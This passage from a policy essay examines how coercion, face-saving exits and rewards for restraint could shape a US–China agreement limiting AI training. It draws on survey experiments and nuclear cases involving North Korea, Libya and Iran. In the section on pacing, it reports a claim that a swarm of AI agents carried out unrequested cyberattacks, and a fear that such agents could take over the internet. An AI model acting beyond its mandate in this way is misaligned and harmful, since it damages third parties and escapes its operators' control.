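Coercion can also make complying politically harder. Dafoe and colleagues call this effect provocation, and tested it by asking Americans online about a confrontation between US and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. Among respondents who read about a fatal Chinese attack, 64 percent were willing to use force to support American claims, compared with 40 percent of those who read about no attack. The first group was also willing to accept greater economic losses, more military deaths and a higher risk of war.

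In a second version, two planes flying dangerously close either just missed each other or collided, killing the American pilot. Respondents who read about the collision favoured stronger escalation, even though they judged China's intentions and military strength much the same as those who read about the near miss. This suggests that a fatal clash can harden opinion without making China seem more aggressive. In a third version, the pilot died in a storm on a routine patrol, and this death had no detectable effect on any of the four measures of resolve. So respondents seem to have cared that the pilot died in a confrontation with China, and were not simply trying to justify a loss.

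The attack did change what respondents believed about China, so we cannot attribute the whole 24-point difference to honour. The experiments also tested responses to deaths rather than to verbal threats. For threats, Dafoe and colleagues rely on historical cases such as the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, when French agents demanded bribes from American diplomats and Americans answered with the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute."

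Dafoe and colleagues suggest, from their review of past cases, that incidents provoke more anger when they are fatal, public and deliberate, and when no apology follows. Under an agreement that relies on sabotage, a missile that killed engineers at a data centre would probably make it harder for their government to accept limits afterwards, however much computing power it destroyed. A covert cyberattack that damaged only equipment would leave that government free to say nothing about it.

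### Which explanations soften the public's disapproval

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in a 2012 survey experiment that Americans punished a president much less for backing down from a threat if he said that new information had changed his mind. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports that calling a retreat good for the country also reduced the penalty, even among people who opposed the president. A leader backing down over an AI agreement could cite a new safety test showing that the banned system was more dangerous than its developers had thought. The explanation would be easier to believe if the leader's own scientists had done the test.

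Most of this research used American respondents, but an AI agreement would more probably require China's leaders to back down. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested five ways for them to do so in a 2015 survey experiment in China, based on a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval of a leader who made concessions rose above the baseline if the leader did any of the following:

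- promised economic sanctions against Japan instead of force
- appealed to China's peaceful identity
- cited the harm that conflict would do to China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations.

Approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, if the leader backed down in response to American military threats. Quek and Johnston conclude that if public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, threats meant to force them to retreat may make it harder for them to do so.

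In December 2021, Nguyen Cao, in *To war or not to war*, gave 1,905 Japanese voters a more painful scenario, in which China had occupied part of the Senkaku Islands and the Japanese government took a tough stance and then backed down. When the government gave no reason, 21 percent approved.

| Reason the government gave | Change in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| It would take China to an international court | +21 |
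| Retaking the territory would cost many lives | +17 |
| China was threatening war | +15 |
| It was asking the UN to mediate | +14 |
| China was threatening economic sanctions | +1 (no detectable effect) |

A good explanation made the retreat less unpopular, but even the best reason left approval at about 42 percent. Nguyen Cao suggests that the economic argument may have failed because Japan had coped with Chinese limits on rare-earth exports after 2010, or because the loss of territory made money seem unimportant.

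Japanese respondents were more forgiving when their government cited a threat of war, but Chinese respondents were less forgiving when theirs yielded to American threats. Japan's strong anti-war sentiment may explain the difference. The wording may matter too, since avoiding a terrible war sounds better than yielding to a foreign power. A coercer that wants China to comply should therefore avoid boasting afterwards that its threats worked.

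UN mediation raised approval in both countries. It also helped in an earlier Japanese experiment in which no territory had changed hands (Kohama, Quek and Tago 2024, *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*). Nguyen Cao puts approval in that experiment at about 60 percent with mediation and 45 percent without any explanation. But all these experiments concern disputed islands, and people may care less about a ceiling on training runs. If so, leaders would find it easier to back down over AI, unless they had already made AI a matter of national pride.

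Explanations that satisfy people at home may do little abroad. Kohama and colleagues found that strategies that reduced political damage at home generally did not repair a country's reputation among foreigners. A target that mainly fears looking weak to its rivals therefore needs a visible concession from the other side.

The coercer can also help with the target's domestic audience. Quek (2021), in *Untying Hands*, found that a state can reduce its opponent's public cost of backing down by reassuring the opponent, making a counterthreat or appealing to shared norms. In the compliance condition, a public assurance can therefore lower q, the chance of punishment after compliance, and it can also lower k, because the target's leader can point to a promise obtained in return.

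### Private threats and secret terms

Audience costs are supposed to make public threats more believable than private ones. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the target has an audience too. In his model, a public threat makes it harder for the coercer to back down, but it also makes conceding more embarrassing for the target. A private threat is less believable but easier to give in to, and it can be just as effective.

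In the earlier example of a public threat, complying reduced the state's expected punishment by 70 but cost it 75. Suppose the coercer makes the same threat privately, and the state puts the chance of punishment after defiance at 0.5 instead of 0.8. With q still at 0.1, complying now reduces the expected punishment by 40. But the leader no longer suffers the 45 of political damage, so complying costs only 30 and the state gives in.

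Kurizaki illustrates the model with the dispute over Alaska's border with Canada, whose foreign policy Britain still controlled. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt quietly sent troops to southern Alaska. The next year, a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge considered the case. Meanwhile, Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would impose the American line if the tribunal failed to agree. The British judge, Lord Alverstone, voted with the Americans on the main points. Britain could present the outcome as a legal ruling, though many Canadians felt betrayed. Alverstone may simply have thought the American case was better, so the threat's effect is uncertain.

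Keeping a threat private may not make it much less believable. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* describes an experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm. Both kinds of threat raised their estimates, public threats only slightly more. Publicity can also make the other side less willing to compromise. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* reports a survey of foreign policy experts in which the American experts were most confident that China would back down while the crisis stayed private. Chinese publicity was more likely to push the experts towards approving a military response than towards compromise.

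Secrecy can make a promise less credible, because people can't punish a leader for breaking a promise they never heard about. If secrecy leads the target to raise its estimate of q from 0.1 to 0.25, complying privately reduces the expected punishment by only 25, and the target refuses again. The coercer has the same worry about a target that halts a training run in secret and could restart it without embarrassment.

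The coercer can make its demand and set its deadline in private, then publish its assurance when the two governments announce a deal. The public would see the promise without the ultimatum. If one term has to stay secret, as the removal of the Jupiter missiles did in 1962, both sides could sign it and leave a copy with a third party, which would publish it if either side broke the promise.

Negotiators cannot keep the rest of the deal private for long. According to a Tufts University report on a talk about secret diplomacy, domestic audiences may feel blindsided by the terms, and ratification can then falter. Members of Congress who must vote on sanctions relief should therefore hear the terms well beforehand.

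### Five exits from an AI violation

A way to back down should spare the leader embarrassment without letting the state keep what the violation produced. Otherwise a government could train a banned model, apologise and keep the model. The options below would work alongside the ladder of penalties by making it easier for a government to take the steps that would end each penalty.

| Exit | Whom it satisfies | How a cheat might use it |
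|---|---|---|
| One-time amnesty for undeclared chips | Officials and companies that fear punishment for old secrets | Declare the older chips to look honest and keep the best ones hidden |
| Treating a breach as an accident | A leader who can blame a company or a technical fault | Break the rules deliberately and blame a subordinate each time |
| Simultaneous steps | Nationalists at home and rivals abroad, who see an exchange | Trade away a project that has already failed or finished |
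| A neutral body's finding | A public that respects experts or courts more than a foreign rival | Dispute the body's authority while the training run continues |
| Conversion to permitted research | Scientists, companies and ministries that would lose staff and budgets | Keep the team and equipment together, ready to resume |

An amnesty works only if states believe it will not be repeated. Suppose a state thinks that keeping some chips hidden is worth 20, and sees a 0.3 chance that inspectors will find them and impose a penalty of 100, which makes the expected penalty 30. Without an amnesty, declaring the chips would bring the full penalty, so the state keeps them hidden. With one, the state would give up only the 20, so it declares them. But if it sees an even chance that a later amnesty would pardon it after discovery, the expected penalty falls to 15 and it keeps the chips hidden. The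 amnesty should therefore have a fixed closing date that only a unanimous vote can extend. It should also bar other members from punishing a state for anything it declares in time, which would ease the cheater's dilemma. Inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, and any chips they found later would bring the full penalty.

Nuclear inspectors have accepted something close to the accident explanation. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier, and said that the government had not authorised the work. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were very small, though its alliance with the United States may also have helped. An AI agreement could make this leniency less dependent on alliances by ignoring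 motive at first. Whatever explanation the government gave, it would have to stop the training run, hand over the logs and surrender the model. Accepting the explanation would only spare it a public accusation and further penalties. A second "accident" at the same developer within two years would count as deliberate.

Simultaneous steps address the problem that Kohama and colleagues identified, because foreign governments see both sides giving something up. For example, the target could halt a training run at the same hour that the coercer suspends a restriction on chip sales. Inspectors should first confirm that the run is still under way and how far along it is, so that the target cannot win a concession by halting a project it no longer needs. The coercer's own public may still object to rewarding a violator, but the exchange is easier to defend if the coercer gives up only a penalty it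 imposed for the violation.

A neutral body lets a leader back down without obeying the rival, and the Japanese and Chinese surveys suggest that this helps. The body should send its finding to the accused government privately and publish it a few days later, so that the government can announce a correction before anyone accuses it publicly. The training run must stay paused in the meantime. Neither side should be able to choose a majority of the body's members, or the losing side's public may regard the finding as rigged, as many Canadians did after the 1903 Alaska boundary ruling.

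Conversion has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows states to convert former weapons plants to peaceful production. A converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory, and inspectors keep their access for ten years. That standard would be too weak for AI, because almost any large data centre can train a banned model. The state would also have to remove the high-speed links between the chips, or split the chips between distant sites. The scientists are one of the main groups with a reason to oppose compliance, and they would have less reason if they could keep their jobs and work on medicine or AI safety. They would still have their knowledge, so inspectors should watch where they go if they leave together.

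## Rewarding restraint without inviting extortion

Sanctions relief, amnesties and paid conversion go to states that have something to give up. A state that never started a banned project gets none of them, and may even have to help pay for them. Critics object that such rewards make starting profitable, because a state rewarded for stopping learns that it can collect again, and other governments learn that building something alarming is a way to get money, chips or trade. On this view, it would be better to accept one damaging confrontation than to keep offering rewards.

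Game theorists have formalized the argument using a chain store that faces possible rivals in one town after another. If the store lets the first rival in without a price war, the others conclude that it dislikes price wars, and they open shops too. The store may therefore fight the first rival, even at a loss, to keep the rest away. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, finds the same reasoning in Machiavelli, who warned that people who see you yield to a threat will extort more.

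Rewarding restraint could invite extortion in three ways. A state may take its reward, restart its programme and ask for more, much as a coerced state fears that complying will bring further demands. Other states that already have programmes may hold out for similar terms. A state with no other use for the technology may also start a programme just to be rewarded for giving it up.

Nuclear history contains few clear examples of countries seeking the technology to make bomb material just to have something to trade. *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, lists seven states that used this ability as leverage, mostly against the United States. Volpe accepts that countries rarely seek the technology for that purpose, because it is expensive and risky. They usually start for other reasons and discover its bargaining value later. North Korea is the best-known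 case, and people on both sides of the argument cite it.

### What North Korea and the United States exchanged

By the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant that could separate plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. In 1993 it announced it would leave the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. The crisis lasted 18 months and, according to some officials involved, brought the United States close to war. It ended with the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* sets out the North Korean commitments, and NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, lists the fuel oil and diplomatic steps North Korea was to receive.

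| Promise | Result by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactors and plutonium plant under inspection | Kept until December 2002 |
| North Korea stores its used fuel and eventually ships it abroad | Inspectors watched about 8,000 fuel rods, which never left |
| North Korea dismantles the plants as the new reactors near completion | Never fell due |
| The United States arranges two light-water reactors, less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 |
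| The United States supplies 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor is ready | Largely delivered, often late |
| Both sides reduce barriers to trade and investment | Washington took small steps in 1995 and broader ones in 2000 |
| Both sides open liaison offices, and later embassies | Neither opened |

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which could produce material for a bomb without the frozen plants. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. Fuel oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and began extracting plutonium from the stored rods. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

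Four months later North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon again for 50,000 tons of fuel oil. It would receive aid worth another 950,000 tons for disabling the plants and declaring all its nuclear programmes. It blew up the reactor's cooling tower in 2008, and Washington removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks then broke down over verification, and North Korea tested a second bomb in May 2009. Days later the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, said he was "tired of buying the same horse twice", AP reported. He said that North Korea creates a crisis and others pay to return to where they started.

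### Exploited rewards or missing ones

The case for Gates's view is that North Korea seems to have sought enrichment equipment from Pakistan in the late 1990s, while it was receiving American fuel oil. It then obtained rewards a second time for shutting down the same reactor.

The opposing case starts with how little North Korea had received. Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, promised North Korea's leader to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and interim fuel. Less than three weeks later, his party lost control of Congress, where many Republicans opposed the deal. An early status report, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, found the nuclear parts moving forward, but negotiators had settled only five of the 14 protocols needed for the reactors. The United States eased trade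 restrictions years late. Pauly notes that some scholars blame the deal's collapse on slow progress on the reactors, but adds that North Korea cheated anyway.

North Korea caused some of the delay itself. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground on the South Korean coast while trying to pick up a spy team it had landed days earlier, and the incident held up the project. North Korea also seems to have begun enrichment years before the reactors were due, so the delay cannot fully explain that decision. But a government that doubted it would ever get the reactors had a reason to keep another way of building a bomb. Internal North Korean records might show whether it pursued enrichment in case the promise was broken or had intended to do so from the start.

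Even if North Korea always meant to cheat, the first payment may have been good value. North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. The two larger reactors could eventually have produced enough for dozens of bombs a year, but they deteriorated during the freeze and North Korea never finished them. The United States spent roughly $400 million on the fuel oil and its share of the consortium that built the reactors. The more obvious mistake was to leave the fuel rods and the plutonium plant in place, because North Korea could then restart production within months and demand payment again for shutting it down.

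### How much capability gives leverage

A state that uses its nuclear programme to bargain with the United States is the one making the threat, and it faces its own assurance dilemma. It has to convince Washington that it will build a bomb if it gets nothing and that it won't if it is rewarded.

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) argues that a nuclear programme gives a state the most leverage when it has only just become able to produce bomb material, a point Volpe calls the "sweet spot". Before then, the threat is weak and the programme is easy to stop. As capability grows further, the threat becomes frightening, but the promise to stop is harder to believe and the state must do more to make it believable.

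| Capability | Outcomes in Volpe's cases |
|---|---|
| Cannot yet make bomb material | South Korea, 1975: Washington threatened the alliance, and Seoul cancelled its plant |
| Newly able to make it | Italy in the 1960s, West Germany in 1969, Japan in 1972, North Korea in 1994 and Libya in 2003: concessions |
| Newly able, but with a weak promise to stop | Japan in 1964, North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2005: deadlock |
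| Able to make a bomb's worth quickly | North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2009: sanctions. Iran in 2013: an interim deal |

Japan won the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato discreetly linked the island's future to whether Japan would stay non-nuclear.

An advanced programme is also harder to give up because more people depend on it. Scientists have learned to run it, officials control its budget and officers expect weapons from it. In 2007 American negotiators offered North Korea rewards at each stage of dismantlement. North Korea took some of the first steps, but a former American official told Volpe that its leaders seemed to decide the rewards were not worth the effort.

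The theory fits these cases well, but there are only about a dozen, and capability alone does not explain why some talks succeeded and others deadlocked. North Korea had much the same plants in 1993 and 1994. Volpe attributes the different outcomes to the strength of North Korea's promise, which is hard to judge without knowing how the talks ended. Iran is the main exception, because it got a deal in 2013, when its programme was far larger than in 2005. Volpe concedes that Iran could arguably get more in 2015 for limiting enrichment than it would have got in 2004 for giving it up. Expanding the programme brought Iran years of sanctions, but another government might still conclude that it should build first and negotiate later.

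### When conceding beats resisting

The chain-store argument depends on the assumption that a state can fight one challenger and be just as ready for the next. Treisman drops that assumption. Suppose a state faces two challengers in turn, each over something worth 15, and each fight causes it losses of 10. A strong state wins the whole 15 by fighting, for a net gain of 5. But the first fight weakens it, so it could recover only 7.5 from a second, less than its losses from fighting. The second challenger foresees this and attacks, and the state doesn't resist. Fighting the first challenger therefore leaves the state with 5 in total.

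If the state gives way to the first challenger instead, it keeps its strength. The second challenger now loses 25 if it refuses to give up the disputed 15 and the state is strong, because it loses the 15 plus 10 for the fight. It does better to give up the 15 peacefully if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the state is strong. The state then ends up with 15 instead of 5. Its concession does not mark it as weak, because a strong state would have conceded too. *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian 2024) also finds conditions under which letting a small attack pass is a sign of strength.

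Treisman gives the example of Britain, which gave way to the United States in three disputes between 1895 and 1903, while it worried more about France and Russia. France did not take this as a general sign of weakness. When French and British forces met at Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, Britain mobilised its navy and France withdrew. Spain under Philip IV instead fought to protect its reputation. War in Italy took money from its army in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in the next five years, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. Treisman offers these cases as illustrations, not as tests of the theory.

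The model only partly answers the extortion objection. Nothing deters the first challenger, who knows that the state will concede. Both challengers also exist from the start, so the model leaves out the possibility that the payment creates new ones. And conceding makes sense only if fighting would drain the state. A long confrontation with China over AI could well exhaust the United States, but cutting off chips to a small country would not.

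### Counting the imitators

Whether it is better to pay or resist can depend on how many states would follow the first claimant. Suppose resisting the first claimant costs 100 and discourages everyone else, while paying costs 30 for each claimant. In the third column of the table, each claimant has an even chance of returning after every payment to ask for another 30, so it collects two payments on average.

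| Imitators | Pay everyone once | Pay everyone, with repeat demands | Resist the first claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 180 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 240 | 100 |

Paying is cheaper than resisting with up to two imitators if no claimant returns with another demand, but even one imitator makes resisting cheaper if claimants do return. Preventing repeat demands is therefore worth a lot even when imitation is the greater worry.

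The last column assumes that resistance deters imitators. If the first confrontation leaves the coercer so weak that two imitators come forward anyway and it has to pay each of them 30, resisting costs 160.

A coercer can also treat claimants differently. Suppose the imitators are smaller states that it could refuse at a cost of 10 each. Paying the first claimant and refusing three others would then cost 60, or 90 if the first keeps returning, and both totals are below 100. If the others expect a refusal, they may never make a claim.

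After one state is paid for restraint, others will expect to be refused only if they can see why the first case was different. Sartori (2016), in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve*, finds that a state's past conduct does not affect later challengers when its willingness to fight is very likely to differ between disputes. Treisman similarly argues that if Washington gave way to North Korea after it had acquired nuclear weapons, that would not show a lack of resolve against states without them. An AI agreement could make the distinction explicit by paying only for large projects that existed before a stated date.

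### Testing the safeguards

One proposal is to give equal benefits to states that never threatened anyone. Suppose a claimant receives 30, and the programme needed to become one costs 15. An abstaining state that receives nothing would gain 15 by starting a programme. Even if it already received only 20, the extra 10 would not cover the cost. But giving 20 to each of 50 states costs 1,000, far more than any outcome in the table. The method is practical only for benefits that cost little to extend to another country, such as access to AI tools that defend computer networks. The Agreed Framework came closer to making an abstaining state pay for a claimant's reward. South Korea had given up its own plutonium plant under American pressure in 1976, and two decades later it agreed to pay about 70 percent of the cost of North Korea's reactors.

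Paying in instalments limits what the payer can lose. When the Agreed Framework collapsed, North Korea had received fuel oil but no working reactor. In 2012 the United States promised it 240,000 tons of food aid in return for a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests. North Korea announced a satellite launch about two weeks later, and the United States withheld the food. Pauly reports that scholars generally find rewards helpful to diplomacy despite the risk of exploitation, and that step-by-step rewards guard best against duplicity. But if the recipient keeps its equipment, instalments resemble rent, and the recipient can ask for more at every renewal.

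Tying payment to verified removal addresses that problem. After Libya agreed to disarm, American aircraft carried away much of its enrichment equipment in early 2004, so Libya could not demand payment again for giving up the same equipment. Removal also leaves the disarming state more exposed if the coercer breaks its word, so it calls for a stronger assurance and probably a higher price. In AI, inspectors can count chips as they leave a country, but a trained model may survive as a hidden copy. The largest payments should therefore be for removing hardware, with little or nothing for a promise to delete a model.

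A fixed cut-off date is meant to stop anyone from starting a programme in order to be paid to end it. A UN carbon-market scheme used a similar rule. From the mid-2000s it issued credits to chemical factories in developing countries for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth many times what destroying the gas cost. To keep people from building factories for the credits, the scheme admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. That rule excluded new plants, but the researcher Lambert Schneider later found signs that some eligible plants had produced more of the gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

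The cutoff date must therefore limit how much capacity qualifies, as well as which owners do. It should also fall before governments announce the talks, or states will hurry to build capacity that qualifies. An AI agreement could use chip sales records and satellite photographs of data centres to establish what existed on that date. These sources would miss some smuggled chips and small sites, and owners who wanted payment for those would have to prove when they acquired them.

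The hardest rule to keep is not to reward capacity built after talks begin, because the danger grows along with the capacity. Iran ran fewer than 200 centrifuges in 2003 and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. The 2015 agreement let it keep roughly 6,000. Under this rule, negotiators would have had to insist on the terms they might have got ten years earlier, and Iran would probably have refused. An enforceable version would start with a temporary freeze that inspectors can check, and would suspend talks about rewards if the freeze broke down. The 2013 interim agreement did part of this by halting most of Iran's expansion before the main bargaining began.

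### AI projects that pay for themselves

A nuclear weapons programme is mostly an expense, so giving it up saves money. An AI project may earn money, strengthen the armed forces and speed up research, so its owner has little need to prove that the project would continue without a payment. But the payer has to match what the owner would lose by stopping, and the owner has a reason to exaggerate that loss.

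Paying to limit an AI project that would exist anyway does little to encourage others to start one. China, for example, is developing advanced AI for its own reasons, not in the hope of a reward for limiting it. The risk that rewards will prompt new programmes is greatest among states that would not otherwise train models above the ceiling.

For those states, AI is tempting to use as leverage. Volpe notes that Japan needed eight years to bring its first centrifuge plant into operation with foreign help, and Iran needed 17 in a more restrictive period. With enough power and a suitable building, a government or company could assemble a thousand H200s in months for tens of millions of dollars. Those chips could reach the strictest proposed ceiling in about a month. The owner could rent them to ordinary customers while its government waited for an offer, so the high cost that discourages states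 from building nuclear programmes just to bargain them away would largely disappear.

Exceeding a ceiling of 10^26 would take a hundred times as many chips, which few states could afford to buy as a bluff. A stricter ceiling creates more potential claimants, so the agreement has to refuse newcomers more firmly. The refusal should be easy to enforce, because most of these states depend on foreign chips, much as South Korea depended on foreign suppliers in 1975.

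Volpe's middle range may have no close equivalent in AI. Producing bomb material takes years, but the owner of a large data centre can switch from permitted work to a banned training run almost at once. States with many chips therefore resemble Iran in 2013 more than North Korea in 1994. They can make a severe threat but will struggle to prove they have given it up. Paying them for a promise alone would be unwise, though paying them for moving chips to monitored sites could still be worthwhile.

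### When better promises attract more demands

Measures that make promises believable can also help an extortionist. Volpe argues that a state can trade restraint for rewards only if the other side believes the restraint will last. Reliable chip monitoring would make restraint easier to prove, and so easier to trade. The payer's reliability has a similar effect. An extortionist can demand only immediate payment from a government that nobody trusts beyond the next election, but may demand ten years of payments from one that can lock them in escrow.

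The same problem affects promises not to exploit a lead in AI. Suppose a lagging state would attack only if it put the chance of exploitation above 0.3, and it privately puts the chance at 0.2. It is already reassured enough not to attack. But if it claims the chance is 0.5, it can demand that the United States move more chips abroad or accept new limits on its models. It can ask for more when better devices for reassuring it are available.

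Patell and Guest respond to a related complaint, that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession. They argue that the United States would be acting for its own benefit, since even a war it won would do it great harm. They also point out that the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War. That is a good reason to offer some reassurance, but it doesn't establish how much to offer, and a rival that knows how much Washington fears a war can keep asking for more.

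Reciprocity is a partial remedy. If a state has to accept any limit that it demands of others, it has less to gain by exaggerating its fears. This works best between states with similar capabilities, since a state with few chips loses little by promising to place them abroad.

A payer can also use commitment devices to refuse. The members of an agreement could pass laws that bar rewards for projects begun after the cut-off date, which would leave their negotiators with nothing to offer a newcomer. Such a law would be a mistake if a newcomer became too dangerous either to ignore or to confront. The law could allow for that case with an exception that requires the consent of every major member. A small claimant would find it much harder to get all of them to agree than to frighten one into paying.

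## Putting the parts together in a US–China agreement

Rules about paying newcomers matter only once the United States and China have an agreement with each other. By early December 2026, they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to any limits.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported an announcement by China's commerce ministry that the first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip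 export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Xi Jinping then paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists outcomes including a standing AI dialogue due to meet next in November, a channel for AI incidents, and a mutual tariff cut covering $30 billion of goods. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

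The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reported. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi and President Biden had made a similar agreement in November 2024, that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026)).

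China's official account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither this account nor the fuller Chinese version by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), mentions guardrails or military decisions, although the Chinese version reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on superintelligence. So far only American officials have described a military pledge, so the United States would have little to cite if China broke it.

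It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. It was still to come on 17 November, and neither Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a session.

### The chip rule before the summit

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls. The new rule restricts remote access, requires licences for exports to five countries from which chips often reach China illegally, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026). A week later, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

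The AI talks had left out chip controls, so the rule did not break a promise, but it will make the next promise harder to believe. Bessent's department led the talks and also helped write the rule, and nothing China could do on AI safety would have stopped it. This is evidence of a high q in the compliance condition, where q is the chance of punishment after compliance.

The rule can also be read more favourably, because it could give the United States something to trade. Rhodium argues that Washington must close the illegal routes before any coherent policy is possible, whether it wants to sell China computing power or deny it. China has little reason to make concessions for access that it can already get illegally. But Washington would need to state what would earn an exemption, and Bessent gave no such terms when he said that remote access "has been curtailed".

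The value of an exemption would depend on China's own chip industry. Rhodium estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use.

| American policy | If China struggles to make its own chips | If China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

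If China struggles to make its own chips, strict controls leave it with less than a third of the computing power, relative to the United States, that it would have if it could buy access. If it succeeds, they leave it with three-fifths. The threat of controls and the reward of lifting them therefore both weaken as Chinese chip factories improve. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, but he also noted that it has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy.

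### What Chinese officials and experts want

Xi says he wants a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. According to Yang and Wang, he also asked both sides to manage disputes they cannot yet resolve and warned Washington over Taiwan. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* identifies a more specific aim, to head off new American tariffs and export controls.

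Chinese experts have been fairly hopeful about AI cooperation. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called its long-term prospects promising. But there is also deep suspicion that safety is a pretext. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In Beijing, an American columnist told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026)).

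These remarks suggest a fear of being fixed in second place more than a fear of immediate punishment. If so, a promise not to tighten controls will not be enough, and the terms of the limit will have to change too.

Thorbecke wants to keep the safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither side can use a shared danger as leverage. That makes sense for the incident channel, which both countries need even during a trade war. It would not work for a ceiling on training, because the ceiling imposes a real loss on China and most of what Washington could offer in return is economic.

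### Pacing, throttling and a halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. His reasons are that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

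The essay sets out three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a sacrifice by Anthropic, but it does not bind the American government or Anthropic's competitors.

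Amodei argues that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will not accept permanent second place, which implies that it will refuse a deal preserving that lead. They argue that Washington should be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

Such a threat could win an agreement only if the controls would stop once China kept to it. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many supporters of tough controls believe that the United States can safely slow down only if something also slows China. Controls imposed for that reason have to continue after China complies, so q, the chance of punishment after compliance, is as high as r, the chance of punishment after defiance. Washington cannot promise to lift the same controls that it relies on to preserve its lead.

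Pacing also lacks a precise meaning. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how it would work, and a target asked to "pace" its development cannot tell when it has done enough. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by setting fixed ceilings. It would also prohibit groups of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead, which they think would last only about six months if the United States paused alone. They would introduce the treaty in stages because they see no political will for the full version today.

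| Proposal | Threat | Promise to China | What remains unsecured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandings of September and November | None | Talks, and warnings of incidents | There is no limit to enforce, and chip controls can tighten at any time |
| Amodei | None in the three steps, though supporters favour strict chip controls | Coordination, if verification allows | China's place if the American lead continues |
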